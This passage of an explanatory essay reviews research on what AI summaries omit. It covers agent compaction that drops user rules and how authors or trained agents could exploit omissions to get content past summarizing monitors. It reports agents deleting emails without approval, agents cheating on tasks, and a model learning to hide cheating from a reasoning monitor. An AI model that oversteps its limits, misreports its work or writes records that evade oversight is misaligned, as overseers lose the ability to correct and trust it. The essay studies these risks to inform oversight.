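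An overseer who has time to check only part of a long summary should check the end, where unsupported claims may be more common. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, scored how well the source supported each part of long summaries by four small models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.74 over the first four fifths of a summary and 0.64 in the last fifth. Three of the four models showed a similar decline, while human-written summaries did not. When Llama summarized the text in chunks and merged the results, the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.02.

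### Newer models still leave things out

The best models now make few false statements about a text they have just read. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without fabricating or distorting anything. But they left information out, and the larger models omitted more than the smaller ones. Different models tended to omit the same information, so a second model's answer would be a weak check on the first.

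*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material ranging from Chinese novels to European Union law. Crowd workers, who weren't told who wrote each summary, ranked the human summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. On five-point scales, they rated the human summaries 0.2 to 0.5 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent. A summary's coherence is therefore a poor guide to how much of the source it preserves.

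Hospitals have begun to use AI summaries of patient records, and omissions are the more common problem there too. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians gave mostly positive feedback on 147 such summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 *hallucinations*, or statements the record did not support. One hallucination described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as severe when it was recorded as moderate.

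### Searching for omissions

An automatic search for omissions must decide which facts a summary should contain, then test whether it contains them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) studied the second step in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They made 80 pairs of meeting summaries that were identical except that one omitted a particular fact, such as a number, a qualification or the reason for a decision. They then measured how often a detector, told which fact to look for, gave a summary without its fact a higher suspicion score than a summary with it. The best of eight existing approaches did so 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

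To test whether a summary includes a fact, Karkehabadi and colleagues change that fact in the source, for instance from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model gives the summary. The probability should fall if the summary includes the fact and hardly change if it doesn't. The method scored 76% to 83%, but only about 60% after a correction for the effect of rewording alone, so it responds partly to the source's wording and not only to its meaning.

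These tests used small models. In Deng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o agreed with experts 98% of the time on whether a summary included a given fact, though those facts may have been easier to spot than a missing qualification. For a strong model, deciding which facts to look for is probably harder than checking whether the summary includes them.

Lin and colleagues used doctors' past choices to find possible omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital records. They took 5,000 hospital stays that clinicians had summarized and trained a small model to predict which of the 2.9 million sentences in the records a clinician would include or draw on. For each new AI-written summary, the system picks the 100 sentences the model scores highest, has a language model check which of them the summary fails to cover, and reports those as possible omissions.

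Two clinicians reviewed the ten most salient candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary as clinically meaningful. When GPT-5 mini judged the importance of each sentence instead, the figure was 3.3. The summaries may have had further omissions, because the reviewers considered only ten candidates at a time. But each summary had to be brief, and some of the omitted facts may have mattered less than what it included.

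### True sentences that change a decision

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Lee and colleagues measured how often summaries of company reports lead to a different investment decision than the full reports do. They collected 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large US companies and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers answer investors' questions. Models reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length.

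Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then played the investor. They read either the original or the summary and estimated the probability that the company's stock would fall by more than 5% in the next quarter, rise by more than 5%, or do neither. The decision was the outcome with the highest average probability over three readings. A *decision flip* occurs when the summary leads to a different decision from the original.

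Some decisions would flip even without a summary, because a model can give different answers to the same text. Lee and colleagues measured this by having the models read the originals again. Rereading flipped the decision on 7.0% of the filings, while summaries by GPT-5.4 mini flipped it on 31.5%. For earnings calls, the figures were 5.7% and 24.9%. Summarizing the filings in chunks and joining the results flipped 30.1%, so splitting the text made little difference. Allowing up to 40 bullet points did not bring the rate close to the rate from rereading. Summaries by different models also led to different decisions on about a quarter of the documents, with some models making companies look better and others worse.

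The team then sorted the facts in each filing into headline facts (which carry the main signal), context facts (which affect how to read a headline), and boilerplate. Context facts made up 25% of the filings but only 9% of the summaries. The 20-point summaries had fewer than two context facts on average, compared with the five they would have had if they had kept the original proportions.

When the researchers added the missing context facts back to summaries that had flipped decisions, 37% of those decisions reverted to the ones made from the original. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts reversed 16% to 19%, so some of the recovery was unrelated to the missing context. The difference suggests lost context explains about a fifth of the flips on filings. It is probably not the only cause, though instructing the summarizer to keep qualifiers did lower the flip rate to 21.2%.

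On an earnings call, the arms maker Lockheed Martin's management said the company's opportunity in Golden Dome, a planned US missile defense system, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. It also warned that problems with older programs might continue despite the losses it had already booked on them. One summary of the call listed Golden Dome among the main sources of new growth and left out the warning. Gemini was neutral on the stock when given the transcript, but predicted a rise when given this summary.

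The point about Golden Dome went further than management had, so a careful check might have caught it. An omission alone can also mislead readers. Suppose a company reports that its sales rose 12%, entirely because of one order that it has since completed. If the summary says only "Sales rose 12%", readers will think the business is growing. They expect a summary to mention anything that would change the meaning of what it includes, so they will assume there was no such order. A checker that compares each sentence with the source will still approve this one, because it is accurate.

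The investors in Lee and colleagues' study were small AI models, and people might react more or less strongly to a missing caveat. A flip also doesn't show that the new decision was worse, but the team found some evidence that it often is when they tried the summaries in a commercial forecasting product. Their figures imply that using ordinary summaries instead of full filings lowered the correlation between predicted and actual stock returns by about an eighth.

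### Scientific findings that grow broader

Summaries often leave out the limits that scientific papers place on their findings. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that turned a result about particular patients into a statement about a whole category, a past-tense finding into a present-tense statement, or a description into a recommendation.

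One abstract reported that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the placebo comparison, and added a general assurance of safety.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized them, 46 to 93 of each model's 100 summaries contained one, depending on the model and instructions. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in medical experts' summaries of the same articles. The rate in the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the rate in the original abstracts.

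Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary, though it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee could only speculate about why. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict standard. They counted a summary as overgeneralizing if it said coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats where the paper said "did not", and they did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims. Some of the changes they counted are therefore harmless, but others could affect treatment, and a reader of the summary cannot tell which are which.

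A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests that models may overuse general statements because they overestimate how credible such statements are. More recent models may have a different fault. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) found that models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra added baseless qualifications when rewriting paragraphs from research papers. AI reviewers scored the paragraphs an average of 0.8 points lower out of 10 after the researchers removed these qualifications. It is unclear whether this habit carries over to summaries, where adding qualifications leaves less room for the findings.

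### Texts written to be misread

Nobody wrote these novels, patient records and papers to hide something from a summarizer. Companies do have reasons to play down bad news, but Lee and colleagues did not examine whether that affected which facts the summaries lost. We can learn little about a hostile author from an average over such texts, because a hostile author can choose the kinds of content that summaries tend to drop. In Deng and colleagues' test, a fact's chance of appearing in the summary ranged from 11% to 95%, depending on the model and on whether the fact was a theme or a detail.

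The averages could also exaggerate the danger. Someone trying to make a passage look unimportant may write it so oddly that it stands out. A summarizer told to look for concealment might then report it more reliably than an ordinary detail. None of these studies tested either possibility.

Automatic checkers have a similar limitation. Lin and colleagues' system learned what matters from what clinicians had chosen to report, so it would probably give a low score to a kind of fact they had never had reason to include. That risk is reasonable in a hospital, where most important facts resemble earlier ones. It is greater when the fact is a new kind of misconduct, because neither the summarizer nor the checker would have examples of it. Measuring the risk would take a trial in which people or models try to keep a fact out of a summary, and the trial should report the success rate of the best method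 they find.

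## What do AI agents lose when they summarize their own work?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked an AI agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model act through its user's computer and accounts. The same workflow had gone well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real inbox the agent began deleting emails in bulk and kept going while Yue typed orders to stop. In a post that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue described running to the computer to stop it. According to Yue, the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent replaces its working history with a summary, and the agent lost the instruction at that point.

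The evidence for that cause is Yue's own account. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the agent's later reply that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. But Yue's question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply is poor evidence of what was in the agent's context during the deletions. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had tried beforehand to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files and wasn't sure she had found them all.

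*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident with a simulated mailbox. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and could list, read and delete 460 emails. Its instructions were to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarized it using OpenClaw's summarization prompt, and the agent resumed after a message such as "Keep going." The team produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times. The agent never deleted an email before the history was summarized, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions.

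The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30 sessions, and in 75 of the 100 overall. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary omitted the instruction and 8% of those where the summary included it. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one of these, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

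### A chain of summaries

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives two reasons for compaction: it keeps a long task within the context window, and a model's responses get worse as a conversation grows. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, the institute's model-testing software, Inspect, starts compaction by default when the history fills 90% of the window. The agent's own model usually writes the summary. The software then removes the older history from the model's input, sometimes keeping the last few exchanges word for word.

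The next compaction summarizes that summary along with the work done since, so the summaries form a chain instead of a tree. Every passage of a novel in OpenAI's project was summarized about four times, but in a chain the oldest material is summarized at every step and the newest only once. Users often give their rules at the start, where the risk of loss is greatest. Each step can also shorten the text drastically. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, summaries of 100,000-token histories were only about 350 to 860 tokens long, and summaries of histories a tenth as long were not much shorter.

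Compaction is useful for studying oversight because its omissions can show up in what the agent does next. For example, a program can count deleted emails without anyone reading the history. But the agent reads the summary to continue the work, while an overseer needs to judge the work. The overseer may also have access to more than the agent does. UK AISI points out that compaction changes only the model's input and that Inspect keeps the full history, so someone who reads that history can see both the instruction and the deletions. A reviewer that receives only the agent's current context, as one of OpenAI's AI reviewers reportedly does, would not see an instruction that the summary had dropped, and the deletions might look like ordinary work.

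### How often rules survive

A *standing rule* is an instruction that limits how a task may be done and applies throughout the task. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 of them, ranging from a ban on sending emails for the user to a request to write all numbers as words. They inserted each rule in the first user message of 50 long chats, 50 histories of agents using tools, and 50 of agents doing research. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each summary still contained the rule. A human checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with all of them.

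On average, only 17% of the rules survived. This average covers eight methods, including two that kept almost nothing and don't write a summary. One of these keeps the last five turns, and the other deletes less informative words. The three open models kept about 9% on average. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model tested, kept about 50%, but it was tested on longer histories and in fewer trials. With the same prompt, its results ranged from 98% on research histories to 7% on chats. Each chat history joined more than a hundred separate conversations, so a rule from the first one could easily look out of date.

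A rule's position in the history also affected whether it survived. When gpt-oss-120b summarized tool-using histories with OpenClaw's prompt, it kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Halving the length of the history raised the share kept from the first message to 59% but hardly changed the share kept from the last. Wang and colleagues infer that a rule is more likely to survive if it is close to the request for a summary, which comes at the end. If so, some rules are lost because the model uses distant text poorly, however important they seem.

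Calling a rule an "important constraint" helped, but not enough. For one combination of model and prompt, it raised the share of rules that survived summarization from 9% to 22%. Naturally occurring rules survived only somewhat more often than inserted ones. The team found 126 natural rules in reports of software problems that coding agents had worked on, and no method kept more than 29% of them.

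### What agents do without the rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often a lost rule leads to a violation. Each of nine tasks began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did routine work before receiving a request that would break the rule. A program checked whether the agent's action had the forbidden effect. Seven models from different companies attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs.

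With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After the history was compacted into a summary, models broke the rules in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Models that were never given a rule took the same actions in 47% of runs, because many of the requests were ordinary ones that a helpful agent would carry out. Compaction therefore undid almost two thirds of the rules' effect.

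An AI judge checked whether the rule was still in 405 summaries from five of the models. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 cases where it was missing and in none of the 90 where it remained. Some of these runs included planted text meant to influence the summarizer, so they don't show how often rules disappear in ordinary use.

Further tests support a causal link. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when its summary omitted it, and in none when Chen restored the rule to the same summary. It also followed the rule when given an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone did not cause the violations. On the five tasks with company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's. Its good record in the main test evidently came from better summaries rather than a greater tendency to follow rules.

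Chen also varied the length of the summary. As the word limit shrank from 300 to 15, the share of rules kept in the summary fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's Social Security number. The summaries may still have dropped both kinds of rule equally often. A model trained to refuse a request will refuse it with or without the rule, so you can't tell from its behavior whether the rule is missing.

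Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller test, in which gpt-oss-120b could respond freely or use tools. It complied with 73% of rules when it had the full history and 32% after compaction, barely more than the 28% it complied with when it hadn't been told the rules. When the rule came directly after the summary, compliance was almost 100%, so the model followed rules most reliably when its context was short and included them. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) likewise suggests that the danger lies in omitting the limits on an agent's actions, rather than in shortening its context.

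### Losses over many compactions

These experiments mostly used a single compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) followed agents through long programming tasks with many compactions. The agents had to rebuild existing command-line programs without seeing the source code. The first message gave them three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked which rules each summary still stated.

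On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. As in a tree of summaries, a lost rule can't return unless someone repeats it or the agent reads it in a file. But some of the increase may come from a change in the mix of models. When compaction started at 160,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run across the study's benchmarks, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. The later averages therefore probably include a larger share of summaries by the two GPT models, which dropped more rules from the start.

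GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary and GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts. When the two disagreed, the judge had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true averages are probably a little higher.

Someone who looked only at the finished programs would have had no reason to suspect that the rules had disappeared. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, changing when compaction started made no measurable difference to the agents' scores, and saving the full history to disk did not improve them.

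Salle and colleagues also examined 44 sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. A model extracted 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction, and 81% of them survived in the next summary. The summaries omitted 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review, and 37% of the instructions on what to leave alone.

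### Why progress survives and rules don't

A compaction summary is meant to help the agent continue its work. Under the Anthropic prompt that Wang and colleagues tested, the summary should include anything that helps with this, including the current state, next steps and lessons learned. An agent has to know what a program should do in order to finish it, but it can finish without knowing that it must not copy an existing one. Salle and colleagues suggest that summarizers favor information the agent needs to continue over information it needs to continue correctly.

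A rule that an agent obeys also leaves few traces in its history. If an agent works for six hours and obeys a ban on sending emails, the history may mention the ban only once, even though it applied the whole time. The work itself appears repeatedly in files, test results and plans.

Asking the summarizer to keep rules doesn't fully solve the problem. The prompt in Salle and colleagues' study included a request for constraints that should persist, and OpenClaw's has a heading for them. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to keep rules to the Anthropic prompt, the share of rules that survived in summaries of the chat histories rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for the open model Qwen3. The purpose of the summary therefore explains part of the loss, but these models still left out most of the rules they were told to keep.

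Progress can also get lost when it exists only in the history. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Partway through each task, twelve newer models each compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from the summary. It succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5. Some failures may be due to a step limit, since the agent could take no more steps than the original run had needed. On web searches, success fell from 53% with early compression to 35% with late compression. On coding tasks, it rose from 64% to 86%, partly because the finished work was in files. Like search results, a standing rule is usually recorded only in the history, so the agent can't look it up elsewhere if the summary omits it.

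Some summaries in that study also presented tentative evidence as settled, which was more common when the agent stopped too early than when it ran out of steps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related fault in agents' long-term memory, in which a stored claim remains without the limits on its use. This occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. As with the pump that passed its test at half pressure, the shortened statement gives the agent more confidence, or more freedom, than the original did.

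### Why the measured rates differ

The table shows the results on a common scale. The figures for the programming tasks are calculated from the average number of rules missing from each summary.

| Test | Summarizers | Length of history | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inserted rules | Three open models, GPT-5.4-mini and two simpler methods | 100,000 or 220,000 tokens | 17% |
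| Wang and colleagues, rules in software reports | Three open models and two simpler methods | About 104,000 tokens | At most 29% |
| Chen, varying summary budget | Models from several companies | Thousands of tokens | 23% to 88% |
| Salle and colleagues, programming tasks | GPT-5.3-Codex | 160,000 tokens or more | 9% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 160,000 tokens or more | 41% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 160,000 tokens or more | 83% |
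| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | Models used in Claude Code | Varied | 81% |

The choice of summarizer clearly accounts for much of the spread, since three models given the same rules and prompt ranged from 9% to 83%. Most of Wang and colleagues' summarizers were small or open models, which lowers their average. The rules they inserted were also unrelated to the surrounding work, so nothing later in the history would bring them up again. In the software reports, agents sometimes repeated a rule as they worked, which gave the summarizer another chance to include it.

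The 81% for real sessions looks reassuring partly because more than a third of the requirements described features to build, which summaries nearly always kept. Summaries kept only about 64% of instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. Chen's histories were much shorter than the others, but so were the summaries, and the tightest limit of 15 words left hardly any room for a rule.

The rate varies between agents, and models released since these tests may do better. But even at the best rate in the table, 88%, summaries dropped about one rule in eight, and losing a single rule can cause an error if the agent's next action depends on it.

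### Agents that have already broken a rule

Most of these losses look like accidents, but Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could cause some of them, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it. Some of their agents began cheating on the programming tasks before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't have caused the cheating. The researchers did not test whether cheating caused the loss, and the high rates of loss for GPT-5.3-Codex may have a simpler explanation, such as weaker summarizing. If their idea is right, an agent's summaries would be least reliable about the rules it had broken, and an overseer who relied on them would be letting the agent choose what to leave out.

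## Can an author foresee what a summary will leave out?

An agent that compacts its own history writes both the record and the summary. Most authors write only the record. A company files its annual report and an investor's software summarizes it, or an agent does its work and a separate monitoring model condenses the log. An author in this position can exploit the summary's losses only by anticipating them. The argument that this is possible has four premises:

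1. The loss is systematic, so summaries drop some kinds of content far more often than others.
2. An author can learn the pattern.
3. The content still serves its purpose in the original when the author puts it in a form that summaries tend to drop.
4. Nobody who could act on the content goes back to the original.

All four have to hold. A hostile author who is right about the first three still fails if an inspector opens the file.

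### Which facts models keep

The first premise has good support. Summaries kept themes more often than details, headline results more often than caveats, and descriptions of what to build more often than rules about what to leave alone. Trienes and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of selection directly in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*. They had 13 models summarize the same texts in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, assuming that a model with less room first drops what it treats as least important.

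The texts were abstracts of clinical trials, sections of papers on computational linguistics and astrophysics, and transcripts of meetings. For each type, the team drew up 10 to 21 questions that a summary might answer, such as which condition a trial treated. They split the full text's answer to each question into single claims and calculated the share that the summary supported. If the full text's answer contains eight claims about a trial's participants and the summary supports two, the summary scores 0.25 on that question.

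Even 10-word summaries of trials covered the focus of the study and the condition treated fairly well. The study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. When an abstract covered adverse effects, its summaries represented them consistently, even though only 26% of the abstracts covered them.

Systematic omissions help a hostile author only where the summarizer and the overseer disagree about what matters. Trienes and colleagues asked 18 experts to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The correlation between these ratings and what the models' summaries covered averaged only 0.24, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. All three physicians rated a trial's statistical results 5, but the summaries' coverage of those results scored 2.5 when converted to the same scale.

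Some of this mismatch arises because the experts also disagreed with one another. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics. The models also had no instructions about what the reader needed. A summarizer told to look for harm, like Anthropic's, should match its overseer's priorities more closely.

### Learning the pattern

An author can't predict a summarizer that behaves differently every time, so Trienes and colleagues generated each summary five times to check for consistency. The models' scores on the questions correlated at 0.98 between runs. That figure overstates how consistent the models are, because a baseline that selected text at random reached 0.92. Averages over a hundred or so documents are stable even when the individual choices vary.

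A stricter test is whether two runs include the same individual claims. Trienes and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Repeated runs of the same model scored about 0.80 on the trial abstracts and 0.75 on the other texts. If summaries include half of all claims, two runs would differ on 50% of claims by chance, and an alpha of 0.80 means they differ on a fifth as many, or 10%. A claim missing from one summary would then be missing from the next about nine times in ten.

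Models also had broadly similar preferences. Models from the same developer didn't consistently agree more with each other than with other developers' models. An author who doesn't know which model will summarize a record could therefore still learn something from a different model.

When the models rated how important each question was, their ratings correlated with their own summaries at only 0.33 on average and 0.56 at best. An AI agent therefore can't be sure what a copy of itself would omit, and an overseer can't rely on a summarizer's description of its own priorities. But the more capable models' ratings matched their summaries more closely, and all 13 models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

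Other findings suggest that omissions are harder to predict. Moving the chunk boundaries changed Wu and colleagues' book summaries substantially, even at temperature zero, and the models that Lee and colleagues tested slanted their summaries of company reports in different directions. A record's author normally doesn't control the boundaries or choose the model, and may not know the summarizer's instructions. Most of Trienes and colleagues' texts were only a few hundred words long, so their figures don't include any variation caused by splitting a text into chunks and merging the summaries.

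Trienes and colleagues show that the ranking of kinds of fact is stable, which is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that the content of a particular summary is not. A borderline passage may survive in one tree and disappear in another, depending on what shares its chunk, while a passage that looks minor beside almost anything will probably disappear in both. This is only a likely explanation, because Wu and colleagues didn't report which facts varied, but it suggests that authors can foresee what happens to a kind of passage better than what happens to a particular borderline passage.

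Whether that is good enough depends on how often the author needs to succeed and what happens if they fail. If each passage has a 90% chance of staying out of the summary, independently of the others, an author who has to hide one every month for a year has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of hiding all twelve. Those odds might deter an embezzler who risks prison, but not a company that risks an awkward question from an analyst. If the summarizer treats similar passages alike, the outcomes aren't independent, and an author who succeeds once will probably succeed again.

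An author can also cause omissions instead of predicting them. In *Out of Sight*, Wang (2026) altered texts so that AI summarizers lost much more of their content, while human readers saw no change.

### What the original still has to do

Making content look unimportant can defeat its purpose, so whether the third premise holds depends on what the content is for. It holds most easily for actions. If an agent deletes a file, the file is gone however the log describes the deletion. It often holds for required disclosures too, because a company may meet its obligation with a note that few people read, unless a court or regulator finds the note too obscure to count.

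The premise is weaker when the content has to reach another reader, because a colleague who skims the record may overlook the same passage as the summarizer. An AI agent that relies on compaction also uses the summary as its memory. If a plan is missing from the summary an overseer reads, the agent has lost the plan too, unless it saved a copy elsewhere.

The fourth premise depends mostly on the overseer, but an author's style can affect it. According to the trade publication CFO, participants in the experiment *Disclosure Readability and the Sensitivity of Investors’ Valuation Judgments to Outside Information* valued a firm less when its disclosure was hard to read, even when they consulted no other source. The study suggests that investors who struggle with managers' explanations either discount them or give more weight to outside information. Obscure writing can therefore attract the scrutiny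 that a hostile author wants to avoid.

But those participants had the difficult text in front of them. An investor who reads an AI summary of the same disclosure may get short, clear sentences and never learn that the original was hard to follow, and so have one less reason to be suspicious.

### Omission, planted instructions and secret messages

Relying on a summarizer to omit something is easy to confuse with two other ways of getting content past it. The differences are clearest in a single example, such as a manager who pays company money to a relative's firm and must record the payment in a ledger that an AI model will summarize for the auditors.

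A manager who relies on the summarizer to omit the payment records it in an accurate ledger, among thousands of routine entries. The summarizer, working as its designers intended, leaves it out for the same reason it leaves out most of the others.

A manager can plant instructions that tell the summarizer to report that the accounts are in order. Researchers call this *prompt injection*. It works only if the summarizer follows instructions in the text it is supposed to summarize, and developers can train models to resist it.

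A manager who uses *steganography* encodes a secret message in entries that look innocent to everyone except an accomplice who knows the code. Even a summary that repeated every entry word for word would not reveal the message to anyone else.

These methods call for different defenses. An auditor who reads the whole ledger will see the payment and probably any planted instructions, but not the coded message. A filter that searches for commands or codes won't flag a truthful, dull entry. Results for one method also don't apply to the others. For example, a high success rate for planted instructions is evidence of how readily a model obeys them, but little evidence of whether authors can exploit ordinary omissions.

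### How training could have the same effect

If training rewards an AI system based on summaries of its work, the system might learn to write records whose summaries omit its faults, even if it never plans to.

Suppose an agent sometimes skips a required test. It always records this in its log, using one of two wordings equally often for no particular reason. Summaries report the skipped test 80% of the time with the first wording and 20% of the time with the second. A grader who reads only the summary approves every run that seems to have no problems, so it approves 20% of the runs with the first wording and 80% of those with the second. If each round of training makes a wording more common in proportion to its approval rate, the second wording's share rises from 50% to 80% after one round, 94% after two and 98% after three. This can happen even if the agent has no concept of a summarizer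 or an overseer.

The same training also rewards the agent for running the test, since a run with no fault to report would always earn approval. Whether the agent learns to run the test or to change its wording depends on which is easier to learn. If the test is quick, the agent may start running it. If the test is slow or often fails, changing the wording may raise the reward sooner.

Wu and colleagues warned that optimizing convenient substitutes for a real goal can have unintended consequences. But they trained only the summarizer, and the novels it summarized stayed the same. A closer parallel is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They penalized a model during training when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated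 but no longer revealed the intention in its reasoning. This shows that training can teach a model to evade a monitor, but the monitor read the reasoning itself, so it is still a conjecture that a model could learn to evade one through what a summary omits.

### Companies with bad news

Companies have to disclose facts that they would rather investors overlooked, and accounting researchers have studied for years whether they write accordingly. Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, measured how hard annual reports were to read, using their length and the *Fog index*:

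Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The result approximates the years of schooling a reader needs. A text that averages 25 words per sentence, with 20% long words, scores 18.

According to the University of Michigan's *Firms with hard-to-read annual reports have lower earnings*, Li's sample covered more than 55,000 firm-years (one company in one year) since 1994. Companies with lower earnings had longer reports with higher Fog scores (a measure of reading difficulty), and when a company's earnings fell, its report became harder to read. Profits were more likely to last at companies with more readable reports. In Marketplace's *Straight talk equals good business* (2006), Li concluded that managers seemed to be trying to fool investors. Executives who owned shares or share options, and so stood to gain from a higher share price, also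 wrote foggier reports.

The accounting professor Rob Bloomfield offered a more innocent explanation in the same broadcast, which is that it's hard to look good while reporting bad news. Bloomfield's *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"* (2008) weighs several explanations of Li's results. A company reporting a loss may have to explain closures, lawsuits and recovery plans, which take long sentences and technical words. The finding about lasting profits also fits this view, because a profit from selling a building takes more explaining than one from steady sales. The university's article also reports no significant evidence that companies use obscure writing to hide bad news that will persist.

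Lo, Ramos and Rogo (2017), in *Earnings management and annual report readability*, looked at companies for which the two explanations predict different results. These companies had beaten the previous year's earnings but had probably managed their figures to do so, for instance by timing transactions. Management's discussion of the results was more complex than the usual pattern would predict, even though the companies had good news to report. If only bad news made reports complex, theirs should have been easy to read. This is better evidence of intent than Li's correlation, although the transactions used to manage earnings may be complicated to describe.

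These studies show that some authors have a motive to write obscurely and may do so, but not that such writing would work against an AI summarizer. Long words and sentences hinder human readers more than models. Length is more likely to be a problem for both, because a longer report leaves less room in the summary for each fact.

### Companies that write for software

*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence that companies adapt their filings as investors begin to process them with software. The researchers estimated a company's machine readership by counting machine downloads of its filings from the US securities regulator's website. They classed an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. The heaviest users were quantitative hedge funds such as Renaissance Technologies, which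 made more than 500,000 downloads.

In a 2022 talk, Cao and colleagues presented results from roughly 199,000 filings from 2003 to 2016. Companies whose filings had more machine downloads produced files that software could process more easily, for example by keeping tables separate from text. Downloads by other readers had no such relationship with the format.

The team then looked at wording. Early programs judged the tone of a filing by counting negative words from a general-purpose list compiled at Harvard. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list designed for financial texts, and many investors' programs adopted it. If companies were writing for those programs, the ones with the most machine readers should have started avoiding words on the new list, but not words that were only on the old one. The data matched this prediction, and there was no such divergence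 before 2011. Among the words on the new list, "restatement" became about a third less frequent after 2011 and "declined" about a fifth.

A similar change followed Google's 2018 release of BERT, a language model that investors could use to classify whole sentences. Companies with more AI-using shareholders then reduced the proportion of sentences that BERT rated as negative. According to the published paper, the effects were stronger for companies that needed outside financing and for those less likely to be sued, as we would expect if managers weighed the benefits of a better tone against its risks.

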